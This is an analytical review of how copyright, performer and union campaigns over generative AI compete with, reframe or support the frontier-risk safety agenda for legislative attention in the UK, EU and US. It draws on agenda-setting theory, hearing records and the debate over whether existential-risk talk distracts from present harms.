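# Copyright, labour and creative-sector campaigns and the frontier-risk agenda: competition for legislative attention on AI in the UK, EU and US

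## The two agendas and how they reached legislators

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two groups asked legislators in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States for rules on AI. Publishers, musicians, film companies, performers and trade unions wanted protection for works, likenesses and jobs. Most of them belonged to established coalitions that had lobbyists, members and allies in government before generative AI appeared. Researchers, safety groups and some AI developers wanted rules against catastrophic harm from the most capable models, including loss of human control over them, a demand known here as the frontier-risk agenda. The two groups wanted different things from legislators, who could give AI only a limited number of hearings,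 debates and clauses.

### Copyright and AI training

A developer builds a language model by collecting and copying a vast quantity of text, then running a program that adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts the next word well. Developers train image and music models on pictures and recordings in much the same way. Copyright lets the owner of a work control who copies it, so a developer who copies a novel for training needs either the owner's permission or an exception in the law. A separate dispute arises when a finished model reproduces a passage or a lyric too closely.

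American developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case, considering among other things whether the copying harms the market for the original. The Authors Guild (2023), the largest American society of published writers, disputed the defence, arguing that most of the books in the training sets came from pirate sites and that the Supreme Court had just refused fair use to a work that served as a commercial substitute for the original. In Britain a commercial developer needs the owner's consent. In 2019, before generative AI became widespread, the EU adopted a text and data mining exception, which lets developers copy protected works for computer analysis, including AI training, without permission unless the owner has opted out.

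Under an opt-out, developers may use a work unless its owner objects, for instance by putting a machine-readable notice on a website or by writing to the developer. The Creators' Rights Alliance, a British umbrella body for creators' groups and unions, wrote to AI companies refusing permission on its members' behalf. A notice on an author's website does little about copies of the book that circulate elsewhere. Disclosure of training data matters so much to rights holders because they cannot check whether a developer respected a notice without seeing what it copied. *(Still) Waiting for Clear Paths Forward* (Lacy and Collett, 2026) traces much of the British dispute to a December 2024 consultation in which ministers preferred an opt-out, a position they later withdrew.

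Litigation has not settled the matter. The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies, after the judge had held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a British alliance of more than 70 rights holders, AI businesses and creative organisations, read too much into the case when it cited the payment in December 2025 as a sign that the fair use argument was failing. Speakers at a conference that Lacy and Collett attended said that over 100 American cases were still running in early 2026.

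### What each group asked for

Rights holders asked for consent, payment and disclosure. More than 40 organisations launched the Human Artistry Campaign on 16 March 2023. *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), published by the RIAA, the trade body of the American record labels, lists the campaign's seven principles. The campaign wanted developers to license everything they train on, including works already inside a model they take over, and to keep complete records of what they used. It also wanted governments to create no new exemptions. The Authors Guild went further on payment, asking for it to cover past as well as future training, and the use of writers' work in a model's output even if the output does not infringe copyright. It proposed a collective licence, under which one body would negotiate fees for many authors and share them out.

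Performers had a different problem, because copyright protects a recording but not the voice on it. A digital replica, a computer-generated imitation of a recognisable voice or face, may copy no protected work. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors, broadcasters and recording artists, therefore wanted a new federal right over voice and likeness, with consent and payment for each use, and sought it through the NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill. In *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024), the union's executive director called a hearing on the bill "of existential importance to the livelihood of our members".

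Trade unions outside the arts were more concerned with managers' use of AI. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, published a model law, Allen and Masters's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. The bill would have required employers to assess the risks of an AI system before using it for important decisions about staff, and to consult unions at least a month beforehand. Workers could have demanded an explanation and a human review of those decisions. Dismissal through unfair reliance on such a system would have been automatically unfair, and employers would have been barred from using emotion-inferring software to a worker's detriment. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the TUC's American counterpart, issued its own principles, *Artificial Intelligence*, which call for workers to be involved from the research stage onward,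 and then through collective bargaining.

The frontier-risk agenda focuses on the most capable AI models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrower systems that could cause similar harm. This standard moves as models improve. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for any model able to do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. There is no agreed scale of capability, so advocates often use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explains. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has been among the agenda's main organisers.

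Advocates of the frontier-risk agenda asked first for AI models to be tested by people outside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause*, from April 2023, adds regulation of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, and measures against model leaks. Advocates also wanted developers to have a duty to tell the authorities when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that disclosing incidents could give evidence to people who want to sue developers, and asked whether developers should get some legal protection in return. The most far-reaching demand was for a power to stop a model before its release, or even during training.

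Unions and frontier-risk advocates both use the term "high-risk" AI but mean different things by it. Allen and Masters call a decision high-risk if it can have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, and even a simple program can make such a decision. Frontier-risk advocates are concerned with what the largest models could do, whoever uses them, so a legislature could meet all of one group's demands without meeting any of the other's.

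### 2023: the lawsuits, the letters and the summit

Creators were suing AI companies before frontier risk made headlines. In January 2023, three visual artists sued three companies, including Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. That month, the picture agency Getty Images also began a case against Stability AI in London. The Human Artistry Campaign launched in March.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated six days after that launch, though the letter reached the press only at the end of the month. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. No major developer stopped, and a year later the Future of Life Institute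 (2024) concluded that safety would have to come from lawmakers.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposed no policy, which probably made it easier to sign than the pause letter.

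Creators continued their own campaign through the summer. In July the Authors Guild sent its letter to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft, and more than 15,000 writers and supporters had signed it by September. In December the New York Times sued OpenAI after talks over a licence fee broke down, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

Between those two events, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models but did not mention copyright. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that a smaller group of countries and the leading developers agreed on state-led testing before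 release, and that Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do such work. Participants also discussed "gates", under which a model would count as dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, but left the idea for later summits. Cheung's *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025) finds that the sense of crisis and the talk of a threat to humanity changed the British approach to governing AI.

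In an open letter to the prime minister on 30 October 2023, which the TUC coordinated with two digital-rights groups, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that artists and small businesses were being squeezed out. So in 2023 the labour side was complaining that frontier risk drew attention away from its concerns. The chair's summary partly addressed this complaint by reporting that participants had noted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms.

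### Who belonged to which side

One established coalition, the Human Artistry Campaign, included the record labels, the Association of American Publishers, the Authors Guild, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO and the players' unions of three professional sports. Such groups had experience lobbying legislators. By July 2023 the Authors Guild had visited Congress twice about generative AI. On the second visit, its staff and its Washington lobbyist met with the offices of four senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

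The frontier-risk side had fewer members and more scientists, but it had some political connections. One member of Congress, Ted Lieu, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and the Future of Life Institute already worked on policy in Washington and Brussels.

Some demands overlapped from the beginning. The pause letter asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and called for watermarks to tell real material from synthetic. The Human Artistry Campaign wanted labels on AI output. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition later said that disclosing training data would also help AI safety testing, and suggested that ministers might consider the two together in a future AI bill.

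Groups from both agendas later joined the same coalitions, most clearly in support of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute endorsed it in March 2026 alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against the development of uncontrollable AI. The declaration calls for off-switches, legal liability for developers and a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until the public wants it and scientists agree that it can be controlled. The RIAA and the Motion Picture Association, which represent big copyright owners, are not on the list of organisations, and none of the principles requires a licence for training on copyrighted work. On this evidence, the creative-sector side of the alliance consists much more of unions and performers than of record labels and studios.

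Technology companies were a third force that did not side consistently with either agenda. Emad Mostaque signed the extinction statement as head of Stability AI while artists and Getty Images were suing the company. Developers defended unlicensed training as fair use, and in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest models. Yet OpenAI, Google and IBM backed the NO FAKES Act, according to the Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper. Their lobbying makes the two agendas harder to compare, because when a frontier-risk bill fails in a year full of argument about copyright, the companies' opposition may explain the failure just as well as the copyright argument does.

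### How outside views get in

In a consultation, a government department publishes proposals and a list of questions that anyone may answer by a deadline. Officials then summarise the replies and ministers decide what to do, but they need not follow the majority. An organisation with a large membership can generate thousands of replies, but the department chooses the questions.

A select committee of the British Parliament is a group of MPs or peers from several parties who pick a subject and call for written evidence, most of which they publish. They question a smaller number of witnesses in public, then write a report with recommendations. The government is expected to reply but need not agree. Unions and rights holders have long experience with this process. In *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*, for example, the TUC pointed out the lack of binding guidance for employers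 on when AI surveillance breaches workers' right to privacy.

Witnesses appear at US congressional hearings by invitation. The committee's majority party controls the agenda and most of the witness list, and the minority can usually name someone. Witnesses submit written testimony, speak briefly and take questions. Those at the Senate hearing on the NO FAKES Act on 30 April 2024 included the singer FKA twigs, a law professor, and representatives of SAG-AFTRA, the film studios and the digital music services (Iyer, 2024). Senators can also send questions afterwards, sometimes about how a bill should be drafted. Thom Tillis, a Republican sponsor of the bill, asked whether it needed a procedure for taking down unauthorised replicas. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, Crabtree-Ireland (2024) replied that such a procedure could help everyone, provided that material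 stayed down once removed.

The EU does its hardest bargaining in private. The European Commission proposes a law, the elected Parliament and the Council of member governments each settle a position, and negotiators from all three then meet in a "trilogue" to agree on one text. Outside groups can't take part, so they have to persuade a negotiator beforehand or publish something in time for the meeting. Creative Commons published the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), from two open-culture organisations, the day before a trilogue session on the Act. Researchers can count consultation replies and hearing witnesses, but for a trilogue they mostly have to infer what happened from leaked drafts and lobbying records.

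### The question

The campaigns over works, likenesses and jobs may have changed what legislators did about frontier risk in three ways. They may have crowded it out by taking attention it would otherwise have had. They may have reframed it, so that "AI risk" came to mean a risk to creators' and workers' incomes. Or they may have supported the frontier-risk agenda by endorsing its demands, enlarging its coalition or winning provisions that both sides could use.

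## What agenda-setting theory predicts

Political scientists have studied since the 1960s how some issues reach legislators while most never do. Their work, known as agenda-setting theory, gives reasons to expect crowding out, reframing and support, and a single model can give reasons to expect more than one of these. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines success as a government choosing an idea over its rivals and formally adopting it. An issue can get legislators' attention, including plenty of hearings, and still fail at that stage.

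### Limits on attention

One issue can crowd out another only if attention is limited. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. In their model, social problems rise and fall in "public arenas" such as newspapers, courts and legislative committees. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at one time. A newspaper has only so many columns, and a committee only so many sitting days. Campaigners compete for that space and time, and need new, dramatic material to keep it. The arenas also affect each other, as when a lawsuit makes news that prompts a hearing, which then makes more news.

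Different problems compete for a place on the agenda, and different definitions of the same problem compete for acceptance. For AI, the first kind of competition could produce crowding out and the second reframing. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna's summary of the model, in which a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number keep some attention through the work of professionals and activists, and most stay at the margins. Frontier risk had something like celebrity status in Britain around the Bletchley summit. The model predicts that few problems keep that status for long, so attention to frontier risk would probably have fallen afterwards even without musicians' complaints about AI.

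Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, made a stronger claim. Zhu, a communication researcher, argued that attention is zero-sum, so one issue can gain only if another loses. An American network newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. Zhu put the competition into an equation:

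ΔP = b Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c Σ(Nᵢ × P)

Here P is the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the change in that share. M is the amount of news about the issue. Qᵢ is the share that names a rival issue i, and Nᵢ is the amount of news about that rival. P, M, Qᵢ and Nᵢ are all values from the previous period. The first half of the equation describes recruitment, in which people who were worried about something else switch to the issue because of news about it. The second half describes defection, in which people leave the issue because of news about its rivals. The constants b and c are the strengths of recruitment and defection, respectively.

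Zhu tested the model on the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, using opinion polls, the front page of the New York Times and three evening newscasts. The deficit and the war drew people away from each other with similar strength (0.53 and 0.47). But news about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, apparently because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant. Zhu also had only 16 polls and filled in the weeks between them by drawing straight lines.

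The recession result may be the best guide to AI, because the two agendas share a subject and several opponents. News about pirated books could make people more suspicious of AI companies, and so more willing to listen to warnings about safety. Zhu also cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one either increased coverage of the others or had no effect on it. Crowding out therefore seems more likely between unrelated issues than between two complaints about the same industry. However, Zhu's test measured the public's concerns, and legislators may behave differently. For government policy, Zhu simply reasoned that setting priorities among scarce resources is zero-sum by definition, and suggested measuring it by budgets, but a committee can add a hearing more easily than a treasury can increase spending.

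According to Zhu, Hilgartner and Bosk also suggested that people first deal with problems that affect them directly and have little "surplus compassion" left for others. This should help creators get elected politicians' attention, especially when the economy is weak, because a songwriter who has lost work can visit a local representative, while the victims of a future catastrophe can't.

### Windows and ready-made proposals

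John Kingdon, an American political scientist, tried to explain why a proposal that has made no progress for years can suddenly become law. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) introduced what is now called the multiple streams framework. In a survey of research on the framework, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of how people make policy when a problem can be thought about in more than one way.

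The three streams are problems, policies and politics. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) explains what moves each one. In the problem stream, statistics, dramatic events and experience with existing programmes persuade people that a condition needs government action. In the policy stream, specialists rework many half-formed ideas, and those that survive mostly seem technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to policymakers. In the political stream, the public mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government affect what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when the three streams come together. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach their proposal to the problem of the moment, a step known as coupling.

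A policy window may be short, and most close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so a solution has to exist beforehand.

The release of ChatGPT opened a window for AI laws of every kind. Rights holders already had a proposal, licensing, which they had used for decades and which courts and officials understood. Frontier-risk advocates had ideas about testing and computing power but had to turn many of them into legislative proposals during 2023. Kingdon's model therefore predicts that rights holders would achieve more during the same window, even if they took no legislative attention from anyone else. Under the model, the failure of a frontier-risk bill is also weak evidence of crowding out, because most proposals fail.

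Kingdon also described how one campaign can help another. When advocates win in one area, politicians become more willing to act in a neighbouring one, an effect he called spillover. For example, a law on voice cloning could convince legislators that they can regulate AI companies. Coupling two proposals in one bill is riskier, because the bill gains the opponents of both as well as the supporters, and a dispute over one part can hold up the rest. This could happen to the promised British frontier AI bill.

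### Images and venues

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how an issue's meaning changes. Their *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991) outlined the book that became *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, which follows eight issues, including nuclear power, through the twentieth century. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", and the industry and its allies in government built institutions that protected it. Two decades later the public thought of nuclear power as dangerous, other parts of government took an interest, and the industry lost its control over policy.

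Baumgartner and Jones call the public understanding of an issue its policy image. Every issue has several competing images, but public attention tends to focus on one at a time, and policy often changes when the dominant image does. People who are losing in one venue look for another, because a committee, a court and a state government may each favour a different image. Policy therefore changes little for long periods, with short bursts of large change. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes this pattern to how political institutions work and to decision-makers' limited capacity to process information.

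If the public can hold only one image of AI at a time, then portraying it as theft from artists should reframe the issue, weakening the image of AI as a threat to humanity even while total attention to AI grows. But the image can differ between venues. A culture committee, for example, can treat AI as a copyright problem while a science committee treats it as a safety problem. Reframing should therefore be most likely where a few people negotiate a single text, as in an EU trilogue, and least likely where many committees divide up the subject, as in Congress.

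The nuclear case also gives a reason to expect rights holders and safety groups to help each other. The nuclear industry had powerful allies until a wave of criticism damaged its image. AI developers are in a similar position, and both groups are among their critics. Each group could help the other by making politicians less inclined to trust the companies.

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on who joins in, so the losing side tries to involve bystanders and the winning side tries to keep them out. If he is right, rights holders will use broader arguments, including arguments about safety, when talks with developers or ministers go badly, and return to licensing when talks go well. Researchers could check this against the dates of the campaign's statements. Schattschneider also thought that a large conflict pushes smaller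 ones aside, because it forces people who disagree about the smaller ones to work together. A bitter dispute between the creative and technology industries could therefore divide politicians whose joint support safety groups need.

### Who organises and who stays allied

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some interests organise much more easily than others. When a law benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to win it, each person has little reason to pay for the campaign. A few companies with a lot at stake can overcome this, because each gains enough to justify the expense. Large groups usually need some benefit that only members receive. The biggest record companies are few and have a lot at stake. Writers and actors are numerous and scattered, but the Authors Guild reviews its members' contracts and SAG-AFTRA negotiates its members'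 pay, so people have reasons to join besides AI.

Preventing a catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people who gave nothing to the campaign. Olson's reasoning therefore predicts that the frontier-risk side would struggle to raise money from the people it wants to protect, and would depend on a few wealthy donors and committed volunteers. A well-funded organisation can also do some of legislators' work for them. In *Where is the Public in Public Policy?*, Baumgartner and Leech describe interest groups as subsidising politicians with information, because their full-time experts study subjects that members of Congress have no time for. They add that this information often directs attention to particular problems.

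An established coalition should therefore get more witnesses and more clauses than the frontier-risk side from the start. This gap would exist even if neither campaign affected the other, so it can't by itself show that one crowded out the other.

Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) point out that Kingdon's framework leaves unclear who acts in each stream and how they deal with one another. Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, from the late 1980s, offers one answer. Sabatier argued that politicians, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share certain beliefs work together for a decade or more. Their most basic values almost never change. Coalitions form around the next layer of beliefs, which Sabatier called policy core beliefs. These are convictions about a whole field of policy, such as who should decide how an industry uses a new technology. Members will bargain more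 readily over the details of a particular law than over these beliefs.

A record label and a safety group may both want developers to disclose their training data, but for different reasons. The label wants payment, and once a developer pays, the label may have no objection to a more powerful model. A union that wants workers to have a say in whether employers adopt AI has more in common with people who think developers should not build certain systems. The framework therefore predicts that safety groups will find longer-lasting allies among unions than among labels. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* fit this prediction, but Sabatier's timescale is a decade or more, and generative AI has been a political issue for only four years.

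### What earlier studies of AI policy found

Schiff applied Kingdon's framework to 63 documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and listed on its website as key strategic documents. The documents total about 2,300 pages, and Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and groups that came up in them.

The results differ greatly depending on how one measures attention. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Officials tended to mention ethics in introductions and mission statements and said less about it when they proposed action. They also often valued ethics as a means to something else. Several agencies, for example, wanted the public to trust AI mainly so that more people would adopt it. One cannot detect this mild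 form of reframing by counting the documents that mention ethics.

Neither of the agendas that later competed for attention was prominent. Copyright is not among the 16 problems in Schiff's final list, and discussion of jobs was mostly about the need for more skilled workers. Value alignment, probably the listed problem closest to loss of control, was in a group of five that together received about 16 per cent of mentions. Warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Economic benefits, research and national security received most of the attention, and could still be the main topics competing with both campaigns.

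Schiff suggests several reasons why ethical concerns seldom turned into proposals. Some concerns went further than American policymakers would accept, some had no obvious technical fix, and some fell outside what any one agency saw as its job. The lack of a technical fix may matter most for frontier risk. A legislator who wants to help songwriters can require a licence, but there is no agreed test for whether a powerful model is safe.

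Schiff did all the labelling alone, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. The study's documents come almost entirely from the executive branch, and Schiff recommends that later research look at hearings, speeches and the text of laws.

Cheung's study of the role of ideas in the British government's response to generative AI treats the power to set the digital policy agenda as a separate source of power. On that account, Britain's change of approach in 2023 was itself a reframing in favour of the frontier-risk agenda. This makes 2023 a poor baseline for measuring British attention to frontier risk. A count that starts in the month of the Bletchley summit will probably show a fall regardless of what creators did afterwards, so the count needs to begin before the release of ChatGPT.

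For the EU, Justo-Hanani's *The politics of artificial intelligence regulation and governance* (2022) follows AI regulation from defining the problem through setting the agenda to making the decision. It attributes the outcome to global economic competition, the EU's institutions and the preferences of actors within Europe. The paper came out eight months before ChatGPT, so it does not cover the later fight over general-purpose models. But it identifies forces that were already shaping the AI Act, which anyone who credits or blames creators for the final text has to rule out as explanations.

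None of the three studies measured whether campaigns by creators or workers changed the attention that frontier risk received.

### An invented example of shares and counts

The numbers in this example are invented. In one year a legislature holds 10 hearings on AI, 5 of them on frontier risk. Creators then begin to campaign, and the next year it holds 40, 10 of them on frontier risk. Frontier risk's share of AI hearings has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, but the number of frontier-risk hearings has doubled. A safety group could cite the share to claim that creators had crowded out frontier risk, and a record label could cite the count to deny it.

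Neither would have shown anything. The answer depends on how many frontier-risk hearings there would have been without the creators' campaign, and nobody observed that year. The same 10 hearings are compatible with very different effects:

| Frontier-risk hearings without the campaign (invented) | Actual hearings | Effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | Crowding out: 8 hearings lost |
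| 10 | 10 | None |
| 6 | 10 | Support: 4 hearings gained |

Frontier risk could lose 8 hearings if one committee handled all AI business and had no free days left. The copyright hearings would have no effect if another committee held them in time it would otherwise have spent on patents or music royalties. Frontier risk could gain 4 hearings if copyright disputes got more members interested in AI.

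A comparison between committees would be more informative. Suppose that creators lobbied the commerce committee but not the science committee, and that frontier-risk hearings rose from 3 to 4 in the commerce committee and from 2 to 6 in the science committee. If the commerce committee had also added 4 hearings, it would have held 7, which is 3 more than it did. This shortfall is some evidence of crowding out, as long as the two committees would otherwise have followed the same trend. With numbers this small, one enthusiastic chair could explain the difference. The science committee may also have taken on witnesses whom the commerce committee turned away, in which case the issue changed venue and the legislature as a whole gave it no less attention.

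Separate committees let a legislature attend to more issues at once because each has its own staff, members and calendar. In Congress, committees also compete for control of issues, and *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) tracks how that control passes between them over time. Strict rules decide which committee may consider a bill, but chairs have much more freedom to hold hearings that aren't about a bill. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) argues that ambitious chairs use such hearings to claim new issues and push rival committees into acting. Because generative AI is so new, it should attract many such hearings, and several chairs could add hearings on different aspects of it in the same month.

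A legislature's carrying capacity, at least for hearings, also depends partly on how it chooses to organise itself. Congress redrew its committees' responsibilities in 1946, and *An Evaluation of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946* finds that the committees affected held relatively more hearings afterwards, and that the issues moved between committees got more attention. King (1994) argues that legislatures adapt badly to new issues if committees' responsibilities rarely change.

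Bills face a tighter limit than hearings. Changes to congressional rules over about 40 years have given party leaders more control over which bills advance, according to a researcher interviewed by the Niskanen Center, and committees now send forward a smaller share of the bills they receive. In Britain, the government controls most of the parliamentary time for legislation. The EU had one AI Act, with one group of negotiators and a deadline. If creators' campaigns crowded out frontier risk, the effect should be easier to find in bills and final negotiations than in hearings.

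### Tests that can fail

Each of the three effects would leave different traces in the record:

| Effect | Hearings | Consultations | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | A committee that takes up copyright or voice cloning holds fewer frontier-risk hearings than a similar committee that does not | Officials drop or postpone questions about the most capable models | A frontier-risk bill loses its slot to a copyright measure, or negotiators trade its clauses away for one |
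| Reframing | Hearings on "AI safety" feature witnesses who speak mainly about income and likeness | The department's questions define harm as harm to creators or workers | A bill on the most capable models turns into a bill on training data or replicas |
| Support | Witnesses from unions or the creative sector ask for safety testing | Creators and safety groups reply jointly, or back each other's demands | Creators or unions lobby for a frontier-risk bill, or win rules that safety groups can also use |

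To claim that creators' campaigns crowded out frontier risk, researchers need to compare similar places or periods in which those campaigns were weaker. They might compare a state that has a large entertainment industry with one that has hardly any, or one committee with another. The claim fails if frontier risk lost just as much attention where creators were quiet, or if the decline began before they started campaigning. Documents can help when there are too few cases to compare. For example, a minister might write that there was no time for both measures, or a leaked draft might show that negotiators swapped one clause for another. Researchers would still have to consider other causes, especially elections and lobbying by AI developers.

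Reframing is harder to measure because it depends on what people mean by a phrase. Researchers have to read the same kind of text over several years, such as one committee's hearings on AI risk, and record which harms the speakers describe. The claim that reframing occurred fails if members kept using separate words for separate problems, or if safety hearings remained about catastrophic harm while copyright got its own hearings. Researchers can also mistake reframing for crowding out. An "AI safety" hearing about actors' voices counts as attention to frontier risk if they sort hearings by title, but as a loss of that attention if they sort by content.

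A useful test of whether creators' campaigns support the frontier-risk agenda is to compare legislators who worked with creators or unions on AI with similar legislators who did not. If the first group later sponsored more frontier-risk bills and weren't already worried about catastrophic harm, the creators' campaign may have drawn them to the issue. An endorsement is weak evidence of support when it takes no effort, and signing a joint statement takes much less effort than sending lobbyists to argue for somebody else's bill. Shared provisions also need checking, because a rule that makes developers list the websites they copied helps publishers but doesn't help safety testers find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

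More than one of these effects could occur in the same legislature. For example, performers might call for safety testing at a hearing and persuade a few members, but party leaders might then give the year's only slot for an AI bill to one on voice cloning.

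## Experiments and attention data: does one AI worry displace another?

Most research on whether one worry about AI displaces another has asked whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. The question here is the reverse, whether campaigns over music, faces and jobs draw attention away from catastrophe, and they could do so even if warnings of catastrophe distract nobody. Most of the studies also measured the press or individuals, who can worry about many things at once. The zero-sum and carrying-capacity models predict competition in legislatures, because their calendars are fixed. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence on crowding out, though they are more useful on reframing.

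### The distraction argument

The day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It argued that a reckless or malicious person with an AI system could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that company research on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) served to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that it could shift "valuable resources and legislative attention" (quoted in Grunewald, 2023, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*).

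Few critics explained how the distraction would work, but Blake Richards and three co-authors did in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. A warning from a famous scientist could then change what everyone else talks about, including ministers. The critics' best example is probably the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. A House of Lords committee later said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

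Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians focus their proposals on future AI.

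The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer debate towards future risks. Google, for example, reacted quickly in 2024 when its Gemini image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they are in many industries, but tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down. They also pointed to California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

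They rejected the second premise too, because attention is not always zero-sum and a large risk can lead people to consider smaller ones. But they conceded that executives who lobby for self-regulation and very abstract talk about systems that don't exist could both distract from present harms. They also conceded that remedies can compete, since cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to keep a powerful model under control.

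The paper's replies on investment and executives are persuasive, but its reply on legislation is weaker. California might have passed more or stronger bills on present harms if nobody had been discussing extinction. The same events could also mean that present harms crowded out frontier risk, although the governor gave other reasons for the veto, including the burden on AI companies. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

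Another reply accepts that people must choose what to attend to, but disputes the critics' choice. *Big bang, low bar* responds to an editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that a bad enough outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. On this view, the critics need to show that the risk is negligible as well as distant.

### Grunewald's indicators

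Grunewald complained in December 2023 that people on both sides asserted their view without looking at any evidence, and then collected five kinds of evidence. Grunewald disclosed working in AI governance, closer to the existential-risk side.

Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which one would not expect if concern about extinction had dominated the agenda. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and liability for AI content. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, but thought an international meeting would naturally concentrate on global risks.

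Data on funding and Twitter followers also suggested that concern about extinction did not distract from AI's current harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, both critics of the industry. In November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Researchers who focus on those harms seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the months when extinction was in the news. Environmental campaigners rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution or habitat loss, but the comparison with AI was inconclusive.

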